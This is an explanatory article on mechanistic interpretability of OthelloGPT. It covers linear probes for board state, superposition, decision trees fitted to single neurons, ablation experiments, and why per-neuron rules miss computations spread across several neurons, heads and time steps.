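# What single-neuron decision trees miss in transformers: features spread over several neurons, attention heads and time steps

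## OthelloGPT, its neurons and its representation of the board

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind present-day language models, takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one, using millions or billions of numbers set by training. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from those numbers what a trained network computes. Much of the work starts from single neurons, because a neuron has one value at a time, which a researcher can record and try to explain. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, to each neuron of a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In the layer where the trees worked best, they described a little under half of the neurons well. The paper lists several things such trees may miss: computations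 that groups of neurons or attention heads carry out together, conditions with many parts, and features that tie one move to earlier ones. To see why a tree might miss these, one needs to know how the network is built and what it stores.

### How a transformer processes a sequence

The input arrives as tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of one; in Othello it is a move. Each position in the sequence is a time step, and at every time step the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The stream starts out as a learned vector for the token, and each layer then adds to it twice. Slightly adapted from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the two additions at time step *t* in layer *l* are:

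$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h^{l}(x_{\le t}^{l})$$

$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

The first line sums the outputs of the layer's attention heads. A head projects the residual stream at each time step down to a shorter vector, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and projects the result back up into the stream at time step *t*. The subscript ≤ *t* means that a head uses only the current and earlier time steps.

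The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and its subscript is just *t*. *Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) points out that MLPs do not move information between positions. They work on what the heads below them have already brought to that time step. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function that flattens most negative values to about zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into one score (a logit) per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

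### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the same player. All the discs in between then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

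Here is the middle of the board at the start, after Black plays C5, and after White replies with C6. Letters name rows and numbers name columns.

```
    start        Black C5      White C6
   3 4 5 6       3 4 5 6       3 4 5 6
C  . . . .    C  . . B .    C  . . B W
D  . B W .    D  . B B .    D  . B W .
E  . W B .    E  . W B .    E  . W B .
F  . . . .    F  . . . .    F  . . . .
```

Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. White's disc on C6 then traps D5 along the diagonal against E4, and D5 turns white again. D5 has changed colour twice without either player playing there. One therefore has to work out the board from the list of moves, and a single move can flip discs several squares away.

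Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on such lists of moves. The model, which became known as OthelloGPT, has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Each layer's MLP has 2,048 neurons, and the whole model has about 25 million parameters. The layers are conventionally numbered from 0 to 7, so "layer 5" is the sixth. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four. The training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability.

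On games outside the training set, OthelloGPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy on games without the opening C5, which removed about a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. The top prediction is a lenient measure, though, because it ignores the probability given to other moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves and found that the total rises as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58.

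Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its error rate was 5.17%. The results below come from models trained on random legal games unless stated otherwise.

A board game suits this research because a short program can replay the moves and compute, for every time step, whether a square such as D5 is empty, who owns it and whether the last move flipped it. A claim that some neuron responds to "D5 holds an opponent's disc" can therefore be checked on thousands of positions. Nobody has comparable ground truth for models of natural language, and Singh and colleagues give this as the reason for working with OthelloGPT. However, the model may be unusual. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, worry that it is much too large for its task, with room to memorise many small rules that a typical language model would have to compress.

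### Finding the board in the activations

The model is given only moves, so it is not obvious that it represents the board at all. Researchers usually test this kind of question with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact, here the state of one square, from the residual stream at one layer. They train the probe on correct answers and leave the model unchanged. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the residual stream's 512 numbers and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer between the residual stream and the scores.

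Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, only slightly better than the roughly 27% they got on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes' error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. Their low error rate therefore depended on something that training had put into the activations, and not just on the probes' own ability to work out the board from the list of moves.

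A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the activations and looked at how the predicted moves changed. They chose a square, changed the residual stream by gradient descent until the probe's output changed to a different disc there, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the model's top *N* predictions, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model made 0.12 errors on average, while the unedited predictions, scored against the same altered boards, had 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. A model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which probably could not do this well on unreachable boards.

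The evidence seemed to favour a nonlinear code for the board, which would have been a problem for interpretability, where much of the work assumes that features are directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found that the code is linear when squares are labelled *mine*, *yours* or *empty* relative to the player about to move, instead of by colour. The model uses these relative labels because it predicts moves for both players in turn. In the example above, E4 stays white, but it is *yours* when Black is to move and *mine* when White is.

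A little algebra shows why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. Let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be +1 for a disc that is *mine* and −1 for one that is *yours*. The disc's colour is the product *s·m*, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of *s* and *m* has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda guessed that Li's nonlinear probes had learned to do so.

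With the new coding, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes that reached 99.6% accuracy at their best layer, compared with 75.0% for linear probes on black, white and empty. Editing also became simpler. To turn a disc from *yours* to *mine*, they added a multiple of the probe's *mine* vector to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.723 without an edit and 0.12 for the gradient method. Adding the *empty* vector, which in effect removes a disc, left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit. The edit worked only if it covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be because later layers still use information from before the edit, or because the model partly reverses the edit.

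Others have since repeated the finding on different models. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) trained models on Othello and on rule variants, including one in which captured discs vanish instead of flipping. Linear probes again recovered *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, and adding probe vectors changed the predicted moves.

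Singh and colleagues tested whether the activations encode the board twice. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 5 (99.4% accuracy), removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three classes. So that layer has no second linear copy of the board, though this test could have missed a nonlinear one.

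The model has separate directions for discs that have just changed sides. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to detect which squares the latest move had flipped. Because few squares flip on any one move, they scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted flips that were real) and recall (the share of real flips that the probe detected). The probe scored 97.13 out of 100 at the best layer. Subtracting the *flipped* direction for one such square pushed the model towards the moves that would be legal had the disc not flipped, with 0.486 errors, against 1.686 without the edit. The effect is clear, though weaker than that of editing *mine* and *yours* directly. It is harder to determine how the model uses this information as it tracks the board from move to move.

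OthelloGPT mostly works out the board in its earlier layers and derives the legal moves from it in the later ones, but not for the whole game. For each position, Nanda and colleagues noted the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares correct and the earliest at which the model's move predictions were all correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Edits to the model's representation of the board still worked in these late positions (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the model was still using it. Nanda and colleagues guess that the model also has simpler shortcuts for crowded boards, where most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway.

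The black-and-white result matters for any method that describes a network through facts a person has picked in advance, because the same activations looked nonlinear under one choice of facts and linear under another.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

The probe vectors are directions in the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect any of them to coincide with a single coordinate. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, one could rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the network would compute exactly what it did before. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing. Rotating the neurons, however, would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does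 not guarantee that they will.

Suppose feature P produces the activations (3, 1) in a pair of neurons, and feature Q produces (1, 3). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither neuron alone represents P or Q. P can still be recovered from the combination (3 × first − second) / 8, which equals 1 when P is present alone, 0 when Q is present alone, and 1 when both are present. P therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single neuron.

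Suppose a third feature, R, produces (2, 2). P and Q at half strength each also add up to (2, 2), so these two values no longer determine which features are present. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in several of them. (In the algebra of Elhage and colleagues, if the columns of a matrix *W* are the feature directions, superposition occurs when *WᵀW* has no inverse.) This works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If P and Q hardly ever occur together, reading (2, 2) as R is nearly always right.

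Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They warn that it is very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks. Still, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

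It is uncertain how much superposition OthelloGPT needs. Two directions are enough to represent the three states of a square, so the board takes 128 directions, and the *flipped* features take another 64. These 192 directions fit easily into the 512-dimensional residual stream. Lin and colleagues likewise suspect that only a smaller model would force features into superposition. But the count of 192 includes only the residual stream's features of single squares, and neurons can also respond to combinations of squares, which are far more numerous.

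Some of the model's neurons do match one readable condition. A neuron's input weights form a vector in the residual stream, so one can compare them with the probe directions. Nanda did this for neuron 1393 in layer 5 and read off a condition with three parts: C0 is empty, D1 is *yours* and E2 is *mine*. (He numbers the columns from 0.) This is the flanking rule along one diagonal, the mirror image of White's reply at C6 in the example above. It holds exactly when C0 is a legal move that flips one disc along that diagonal.

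## Fitting a decision tree to one neuron

We can learn little from one hand-picked neuron such as 1393 about the other 2,047 in its layer. Before anyone fitted trees, Lin and colleagues had looked for more neurons of this kind in the early and later layers.

### Neurons that follow rules

Their most closely studied early example is neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421). The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* begins with one position early in a game. After layer 0, a linear probe gave square C4 about equal chances of being *mine* and *yours*. After layer 1, the probe correctly classified C4 as *yours*. L1N421 contributed about 37% of that change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from A4 being the last move. The path from "A4 was the last move" through L1N421 to "C4 is *yours*" therefore accounts for 20–25% of the change. Two other neurons, which act on the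 same column of squares, contributed another 30%.

The neuron's output vector pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards *yours*. These squares lie directly below A4, which is on the top edge of the board. The push makes sense if the opponent has just played A4 and captured discs downwards, because those discs now belong to the opponent. But a move at A4 can also capture only along the top row or a diagonal. In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, at least one of B4 and C4 was not *yours* after A4 was played. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty, and L1N421 stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares held discs but at least one was *mine*. The neuron still fired in those seven games and pushed the board representation in the wrong direction, but later layers corrected the error by layer 4 at the latest.

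The rule that fits all 50 games is that the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards *yours* if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are both occupied. D4 is one of the four starting squares, so it is never empty and needs no check. The case study also traced how the network checks B4. A neuron in layer 0, L0N377, fires when a player takes A4 before anyone has played B4, and its output lowers the input to L1N421. Three attention heads carry the information about B4 forward from the earlier time step.

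So the rule describes the neuron's behaviour exactly in these games, but it is only a rule of thumb about Othello. It also applies to only one place on the board and does not carry over to other columns. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that OthelloGPT computes the whole board by adding up many such local rules, which are often but not always right. They call this a "bag of heuristics". As evidence, they point out that the probe's reading of a square often swings back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if the model were adding up fallible rules. They could not rule out that the model also has a compact general algorithm.

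Lin and colleagues searched the later layers more systematically. They called a line of discs that makes a particular move legal a board pattern, and counted 1,036 of these, 15 to 18 for each square. They treated every neuron as an on-or-off detector and scored it by F1 on 60,000 board states. They found 610 neurons that detected a set of patterns for one move with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4, 5 and 6, these neurons covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

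In layers 3 to 6, removing one of these neurons changed the probability of the move in question by −1.5% on average, and that of other squares by 0.03%. The drop is in the expected direction, but its small size suggests that no single neuron contributes much to the decision. In the final layer, removing a pattern neuron instead raised the move's probability by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suspect that these last neurons lower the probability of moves that would otherwise get too much, since training on random games rewards the model for giving all legal moves equal probability. They also found what they call clock neurons, which respond mainly to how far the game has gone, whatever the moves were.

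Each board pattern is an AND of conditions on single squares, and a neuron that detects several patterns is an OR of those ANDs, a form called disjunctive normal form (DNF). Lin and colleagues found L1N421 by tracing one position by hand, and found the pattern neurons by testing for a kind of rule they had written down beforehand. Singh and colleagues wanted a method that would find a neuron's rule without doing either.

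### Growing the tree

For every time step in a set of games, Singh and colleagues recorded a neuron's activation along with 320 input predicates, each either true or false:

| Predicates | Number |
|---|---|
| Square is *mine*, *yours* or *empty* | 64 × 3 = 192 |
| Square was the last move | 64 |
| Last move flipped the disc on this square | 64 |

Linear probes have directions in the residual stream for these same facts. These facts are enough to state the rules for L1N421 (A4 was the last move, B4 is not empty, C4 is not empty) and neuron 1393.

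A regression tree predicts a number, here the activation, by sorting positions into groups. It starts with all positions in one group, splits them by the truth of one predicate, splits each resulting group by another, and so on. The prediction for a final group, called a leaf, is the average activation of the positions in it. At each group *S*, the algorithm tries every predicate *p* and computes how much the split would reduce the variance of the activation:

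$$\Delta(p) = \mathrm{Var}(S) - \frac{|S_1|}{|S|}\mathrm{Var}(S_1) - \frac{|S_0|}{|S|}\mathrm{Var}(S_0)$$

Here *S*₁ holds the positions where *p* is true, *S*₀ those where it is false, and the bars count positions. The algorithm keeps the predicate with the largest Δ. If *q* is the share of positions where *p* is true, and *ā*₁ and *ā*₀ are the average activations on the two sides, the same quantity can be written more simply:

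$$\Delta(p) = q(1-q)(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)^2$$

A predicate therefore scores well if the neuron's average activation differs a lot between the two sides and neither side is tiny.

Without limits, the algorithm would keep splitting until it had memorised the data. Singh and colleagues stopped it at depth 4, so each path has at most four conditions and each tree at most 16 leaves. They also split only groups of at least 100 positions and required at least 50 positions in each leaf. To choose the amount of data, they trained simpler trees, which predict only whether a neuron is on or off, on 60, 600, 6,000, 12,000 and 30,000 games and tested them on 500 others. The number of neurons with a good fit hardly grew beyond about 6,000 games, so they used 6,000 for the regression trees.

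### From the tree to a rule

As an invented example with round numbers, suppose a neuron resembles neuron 1393 but detects two patterns on the same diagonal. Its activation is 1 when a move at C0 would flip one disc (C0 is empty, D1 is *yours*, E2 is *mine*) or two discs (C0 is empty, D1 and E2 are *yours*, F3 is *mine*), and 0 otherwise. It fires in 600 of 10,000 positions.

C0 is empty in 4,000 of the positions, and the neuron's average there is 600/4,000 = 0.15. Elsewhere the average is 0. Splitting on "C0 is empty" thus reduces the variance by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0054. Suppose that D1 is *yours* in 4,500 positions, with an average of 0.133. Splitting on that would reduce the variance by only 0.0044. If no other predicate does better, the tree starts with C0. Continuing in the same way might give this tree, with the average activation and the number of positions at each leaf:

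```
C0 empty?
  no  -> 0.0   (6,000)
  yes -> D1 yours?
           no  -> 0.0   (3,000)
           yes -> E2 mine?
                    yes -> 1.0   (400)
                    no  -> F3 mine?
                             yes -> 0.8   (250)
                             no  -> 0.0   (350)
```

The next step is to decide which leaves count as "the neuron is active". Singh and colleagues used Otsu's threshold, a method from image processing for separating dark pixels from light ones. It splits a list of values into a low group and a high group at the point where *w*₀*w*₁(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)² is largest, where *w* is each group's share of the values and *μ* is its average. This is the same formula used to split the tree, applied to a cut-off value instead of a predicate. In the example, the zeros fall in the low group and the leaves at 1.0 and 0.8 in the high group.

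Each active leaf has one path leading to it from the top of the tree. Joining the answers along a path with AND, and the paths with OR, gives the rule:

(C0 empty AND D1 *yours* AND E2 *mine*) OR (C0 empty AND D1 *yours* AND E2 not *mine* AND F3 *mine*)

The first half is exactly right. The second half is slightly too broad, because "E2 is not *mine*" also covers positions where E2 is empty, and in those C0 is not legal along this diagonal. There are 50 such positions in the example, which is why that leaf averages 0.8 and not 1. A fifth condition would exclude them, but the depth limit rules it out. (Four would also have been enough if the tree had split on "E2 is *yours*" where it split on "E2 is *mine*". The algorithm takes the best split available at each step and never goes back to reconsider one.)

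The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the activation's variance that the tree explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

where *aᵢ* is the neuron's activation in position *i*, *âᵢ* the tree's prediction and *ā* the overall average. For the example, the squared errors add up to 40 and the total in the denominator is 564, so R² is 0.93. A slightly wrong rule can still score very well.

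### How well the trees fit

In layer 5, trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that about half of the layer's neurons follow compact rules, and think the rest probably take part in computations that are more distributed or do not follow rules.

The cut-off of 0.7 is a convention, and it leaves up to 30% of a neuron's variance unexplained, for reasons that can be very different. In the earlier example, a neuron fires in 600 of 10,000 positions, always with activation 1. Suppose that the tree identifies 420 of them perfectly and misses the other 180, perhaps because they belong to another pattern. R² is then about 0.69. If the tree instead identifies all 600, but the activations in those positions vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.63, R² is about 0.7, even though the tree predicts exactly when the neuron fires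 and errs only about how strongly. R² alone doesn't distinguish these cases. For the same reason, an R² below 0.7 does not by itself show that a neuron follows no rule.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, attributes much of the shortfall to superposition, which in Zhang's account limits the trees to an R² of about 0.8. Zhang trained a sparse dictionary, which rewrites a layer's computation as a few active units out of thousands, on a model of 6×6 Othello and fitted trees to those units instead. Many of these trees reached an F1 above 0.99. This makes superposition a plausible cause, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the model and the board are different and F1 measures only whether a unit is on or off, ignoring errors in strength that lower R². The near-perfect fits were also concentrated in the early layers. Trees reached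 an F1 above 0.99 for 58.1% of the units that replaced the MLP in layer 0, but for only 1.8% in layer 5.

Singh and colleagues compared their trees with two other ways of predicting a neuron's activation from the same kind of facts. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, gives a short list of predicates but can only add up their effects. If a neuron is active only when three conditions all hold, a sum of three equal weights will still reach two thirds of its full value when just two of them hold. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, avoids this problem by producing an ordered list of AND rules for when a neuron is strongly active.

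To find out which predicates matter most to RIPPER, Singh and colleagues gave each predicate *f* a weight:

$$w(f) = \sum_{r:\, f \in r} F_1 \times \frac{1}{|r|} \times \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(r)^{0.7}}$$

The sum runs over the rules *r* that contain *f*. A predicate gets more weight from rules that predict the neuron well (high F1), are short (small |*r*|) and come early in the list (low rank). Only predicates with weights at least two standard deviations above the average were kept.

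Singh and colleagues also compared each neuron's input weight vector with the probe directions, as Nanda had done for neuron 1393, and picked out the directions with unusually high or low similarity. This involves no fitting to activations, so it gives a partly independent list of what the neuron responds to. They compared lists of predicates using two scores. Containment is the share of one list that also appears in the other, and the Jaccard score is the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. If a rule contains three predicates and the list from the weights contains the same three plus three more, the containment of the rule in the weights is 1 and the Jaccard score is 0.5. High containment with a low Jaccard score therefore means that the shorter list is correct but incomplete.

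Even a correct rule describes only when a neuron is active. To find out what that activity does, one still has to examine the neuron's output vector. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they detect that the last move flipped the disc on G2. Two of the top four wrote "G2 is *yours*" into the residual stream, as one would expect, since the opponent had just captured that disc. The other two had different functions related to G2.

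### Removing the neurons behind a rule

High R² values do not guarantee that the model depends on the rules. One test, which Singh and colleagues also used, is to replace a whole layer's activations with the trees' predictions and compare the result with mean ablation, which sets every neuron to its average. Mean ablation is the natural baseline because it is equivalent to giving every neuron a tree with no splits, which has an R² of 0. Unlike separate R² scores, the test also accounts for how the errors of all 2,048 predictions combine in the residual stream, where they can cancel or build up.

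A more specific test is to remove the neurons whose trees contain a certain pattern and check whether the model can still predict the moves that depend on it. The result depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. Singh and colleagues set the neurons for a legal move at D1 to zero and counted the prediction as accurate if D1 stayed among the model's top *N* moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves. In one position, D1's logit fell from 8.56 to 4.05. The prediction still counted as accurate because the illegal moves were well below that, at about 2.19. Yet a drop of 4.51 divides D1's odds by about 90 relative to any move whose logit has not changed. In another position, the logit fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves, so the prediction counted as wrong.

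The most informative experiment measured probabilities instead. For each of 48 squares, Singh and colleagues took two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They chose patterns equally far from the centre of the board so that this distance would not skew the comparison. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control, then ablated the neurons whose rules matched the target. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where the target pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of cases where the control pattern did.

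This is good evidence that the rules describe something the model uses. Severe losses were ten times as common for the pattern named in the rules as for the other pattern, even though both figures concern the same square and the same ablated neurons. If those neurons merely promoted the square in general, or if ablation did diffuse damage to the network, severe losses should have been about equally common for both patterns.

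However, in 92.3% of the target cases the move kept more than 1% of its probability. Some of these moves may have lost a lot, since a fall to 5% would still be above that threshold, but the model clearly did not depend on the ablated neurons alone. Neurons in other layers could have made up for them, since Lin and colleagues had found that many detect the same patterns. Neurons with a poor tree fit may also each contribute a little. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, kept only the neurons that matched a set of disc-flipping rules and, outside the later layers, predicted flips no better than with every neuron ablated. This is some direct evidence that rule-following neurons are not enough on their own.

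### The gaps that Singh and colleagues name

Fitting a separate tree to each neuron assumes that the neuron is the right unit to explain. Singh and colleagues point out that groups of neurons or attention heads may compute something together, and a relation that appears only in their joint activity may not show up as a clear rule in any single neuron.

Trees can also miss long conditions. Singh and colleagues give the example of an AND with five parts, which a tree of depth 4 cannot express in a single path. They also mention continuous features. A neuron whose activation rises smoothly with some quantity has no natural on-or-off rule, so a tree can only approximate it in steps.

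Finally, the trees miss computation across time steps. The 320 predicates describe the current board, the last move and the discs it flipped, and contain nothing about earlier moves except what remains visible on the board. A neuron may depend on more of the game's history than that, or on what the model represented at earlier time steps. To address these gaps, Singh and colleagues propose fitting trees to subspaces spanned by several neurons, allowing deeper logical conditions, and adding features coupled across time.

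## Computations spread over several neurons

In the earlier example with features P and Q, a weighted combination of two neurons recovered P, although neither neuron represented P alone. With only two features, a tree can still describe each neuron completely by testing both. With more features, the tree reaches its limit on the number of tests before it has covered them all.

### Sixteen features in sixteen neurons

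A scaled Hadamard matrix can mix many features into equally many neurons. *ButterflyQuant* (2025), a paper on storing language models in very few bits, gives the definition by repeated doubling:

$$H_1 = [1], \qquad H_{2n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} H_n & H_n \\ H_n & -H_n \end{bmatrix}$$

Four doublings give a 16×16 matrix whose entries are all +1/4 or −1/4. Suppose 16 independent ±1 features feed 16 linear neurons through this matrix. Each neuron's activation is then a quarter of a signed sum of all 16 features, with a different pattern of signs for each neuron.

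A tree fitted to one of these neurons can use the 16 facts "*s*ⱼ is +1" as its predicates. Whichever feature the tree splits on first, the neuron's average is 1/4 on one side and −1/4 on the other. By the splitting formula given earlier, this reduces the variance by ½ × ½ × (½)² = 1/16. The neuron's total variance is 1, and each further level of splits on new features removes another 1/16. A tree of depth 4 therefore reaches an R² of only 4/16 = 0.25 for each of the 16 neurons. Reaching the usual cut-off of 0.7 would take paths of up to 12 splits and more than 2,000 leaves.

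Multiplying the 16 activations by the same matrix again undoes the mixing and recovers the features. A tree fitted to one recovered feature needs only one split to reach an R² of 1. All 16 features can therefore be read exactly from the group, but a method that examines one neuron at a time would find no compact rule for any of the 16 neurons.

The limit is easy to prove in general. Suppose a neuron is a sum of *m* independent terms, each a ±1 feature times a weight of the same size, so that each term has the same variance *v*. A path of *d* questions fixes at most *d* of the features. The answers carry no information about the others, so at least *m* − *d* terms still vary freely within the leaf, and their variances add up. Hence

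$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid \mathrm{leaf})]}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} \le 1 - \frac{(m-d)v}{mv} = \frac{d}{m}$$

If the weights differ in size, the limit becomes the share of the variance that comes from the *d* largest terms, so a tree can still approximate a neuron with a few dominant inputs well. If the features are correlated, testing one also gives information about others, and a tree can do better than *d*/*m*. Neighbouring squares on an Othello board are correlated, so we can't use 0.25 as a prediction for OthelloGPT.

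More data or a better search would not remove the limit, since the proof does not depend on how the algorithm chooses its questions. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, find a similar limit for trees that learn from limited data. They attribute it to the way a tree predicts, by averaging only over the positions in one leaf, rather than to taking the best split at each step. A tree has to learn the effect of *s*₅ separately in each branch. A sum of several trees can keep such terms separate, as *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) shows under idealised conditions.

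A linear regression would describe each of the 16 neurons exactly, with one weight per feature. Singh and colleagues found that the lasso, a form of linear regression, consistently explained less of the variance in OthelloGPT's neurons than the trees did. If most of the poorly fitted neurons were plain sums of a modest number of the 320 predicates, the lasso should have done well on them. Some neurons may still be sums of this kind, and others may mix facts missing from the list, but the overall comparison is evidence against simple mixing as the main explanation for the poor fits.

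### What a nonlinearity changes

Linear neurons, like the residual stream, have no special set of axes, so their activations can be rotated without changing the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match. *QuaRot* (2024) does this to the activations that pass between a language model's blocks. The nonlinear function inside an MLP, however, gives its neurons a special set of axes.

If the 16 neurons in the example apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the best tree of depth 4 explains only about 19% of a neuron's variance. No other function would raise this above 25%. Any function of the sum each neuron computes can be written as a weighted sum of single features and products of two, three or more features. Terms with the same number of features have weights of equal magnitude. A tree accounts for a term only if it tests every feature in it. Four tests cover 4 of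 the 16 single features but only 6 of the 120 pairs, and the share shrinks further for larger products.

The ReLU also makes the recovered features less exact. Since ReLU(*a*) = (*a* + |*a*|)/2, undoing the rotation now returns *s*ⱼ/2 plus a remainder that depends on the absolute values of the activations. Over all 16 combinations, one split on each recovered feature explains about 72% of the variance instead of 100%. The directions are still far easier to read than the neurons. But to keep these features intact, a network has to use more neurons for them (for instance by pairing each neuron with one that has the opposite input, because ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(−*a*) = *a*) or keep them closer to single neurons. Elhage and colleagues described this pressure to align features with neurons.

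### Mixtures, copies and partial rules

In the Hadamard example, the feature is a direction, and no short rule describes any individual neuron. Two other arrangements also count as "distributed", although a decision tree may describe every neuron in them very well.

Some neurons are redundant. If ten neurons all detect the same board pattern and each adds the same amount to the logit of D1, their ten trees will all give the same correct rule for when the neurons fire. A researcher who then removes one neuron and sees almost no change may wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

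In the other arrangement, the neurons follow different rules, each too weak or too broad to settle the answer alone. An example is L1N421, the neuron that sometimes pushed B4, C4 and D4 the wrong way until later layers corrected it. Its rule is readable, but the state the model computes for C4 depends on the combined effect of L1N421 and many other neurons. The trees describe the individual rules well but don't show how their effects add up.

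The ablation results for OthelloGPT fit copies and partial rules about equally well. When Singh and colleagues removed the neurons whose rules matched a target pattern, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of target cases and 7.9% of control cases. The move kept at least a tenth of its probability in the other two thirds or so of target cases. The contrast was weaker when the test included the 12 squares around the starting discs, where the probability fell below 1% in 5.8% of target cases and 1.5% of control cases. Singh and colleagues suspect that more of the behaviour is shared among those squares.

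They found that the residual stream after layer 5 has no second linear copy of the board, but neurons could still be redundant. Many neurons can write to the same direction, and together they produce only one copy.

### Maar's test of disc-flipping neurons

Lin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" is a theory of partial rules, and Maar tested one version of it. The idea came from single cases. In one position, the attention heads in layer 1 had written "D3 is *mine*" into the residual stream, and the MLP then wrote "D3 is flipped" and "D3 is *yours*". Maar traced the correction to a single neuron, L1N1411. Its input weights suggest that it responds when a move at F5, G6 or H7 captures the discs along the diagonal as far as C2, which is already *yours*. (Columns again start from 0.)

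Maar generalised this to a family of rules. Each rule consists of a square that holds a *yours* disc, a direction, and the number of *mine* discs, from one to six, that have to flip before the line reaches that square. For every pair of rule and neuron, Maar compared the neuron's average activation when the rule was true and when it was false, over 10,000 games, and counted the neuron as following the rule if the difference was above 0.17. Most rules had few or no neurons, but some had a great many, especially in the later layers.

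The value 0.17 comes from the model's nonlinear function, GELU, which never goes below about −0.17. A larger difference therefore guarantees that the neuron's average is positive when the rule holds. The neuron may still be active when the rule doesn't hold, so one that responds to many unrelated things can pass. The threshold can also exclude neurons that matter. If 40 neurons each rise by 0.1 when a disc has to flip, none passes, though their combined effect may be large. A neuron that turns off when a disc has to flip doesn't pass either.

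For each move, Maar worked out which rules were true, kept the neurons assigned to those rules and set all the others to their average activation. A linear probe then read from the residual stream which discs had flipped. Maar scored only squares where the probe's reading of the unablated model changed in that layer, from flipped to not flipped or the reverse, and counted how often the probe gave the same new reading for the ablated model. As a baseline, Maar ablated every neuron.

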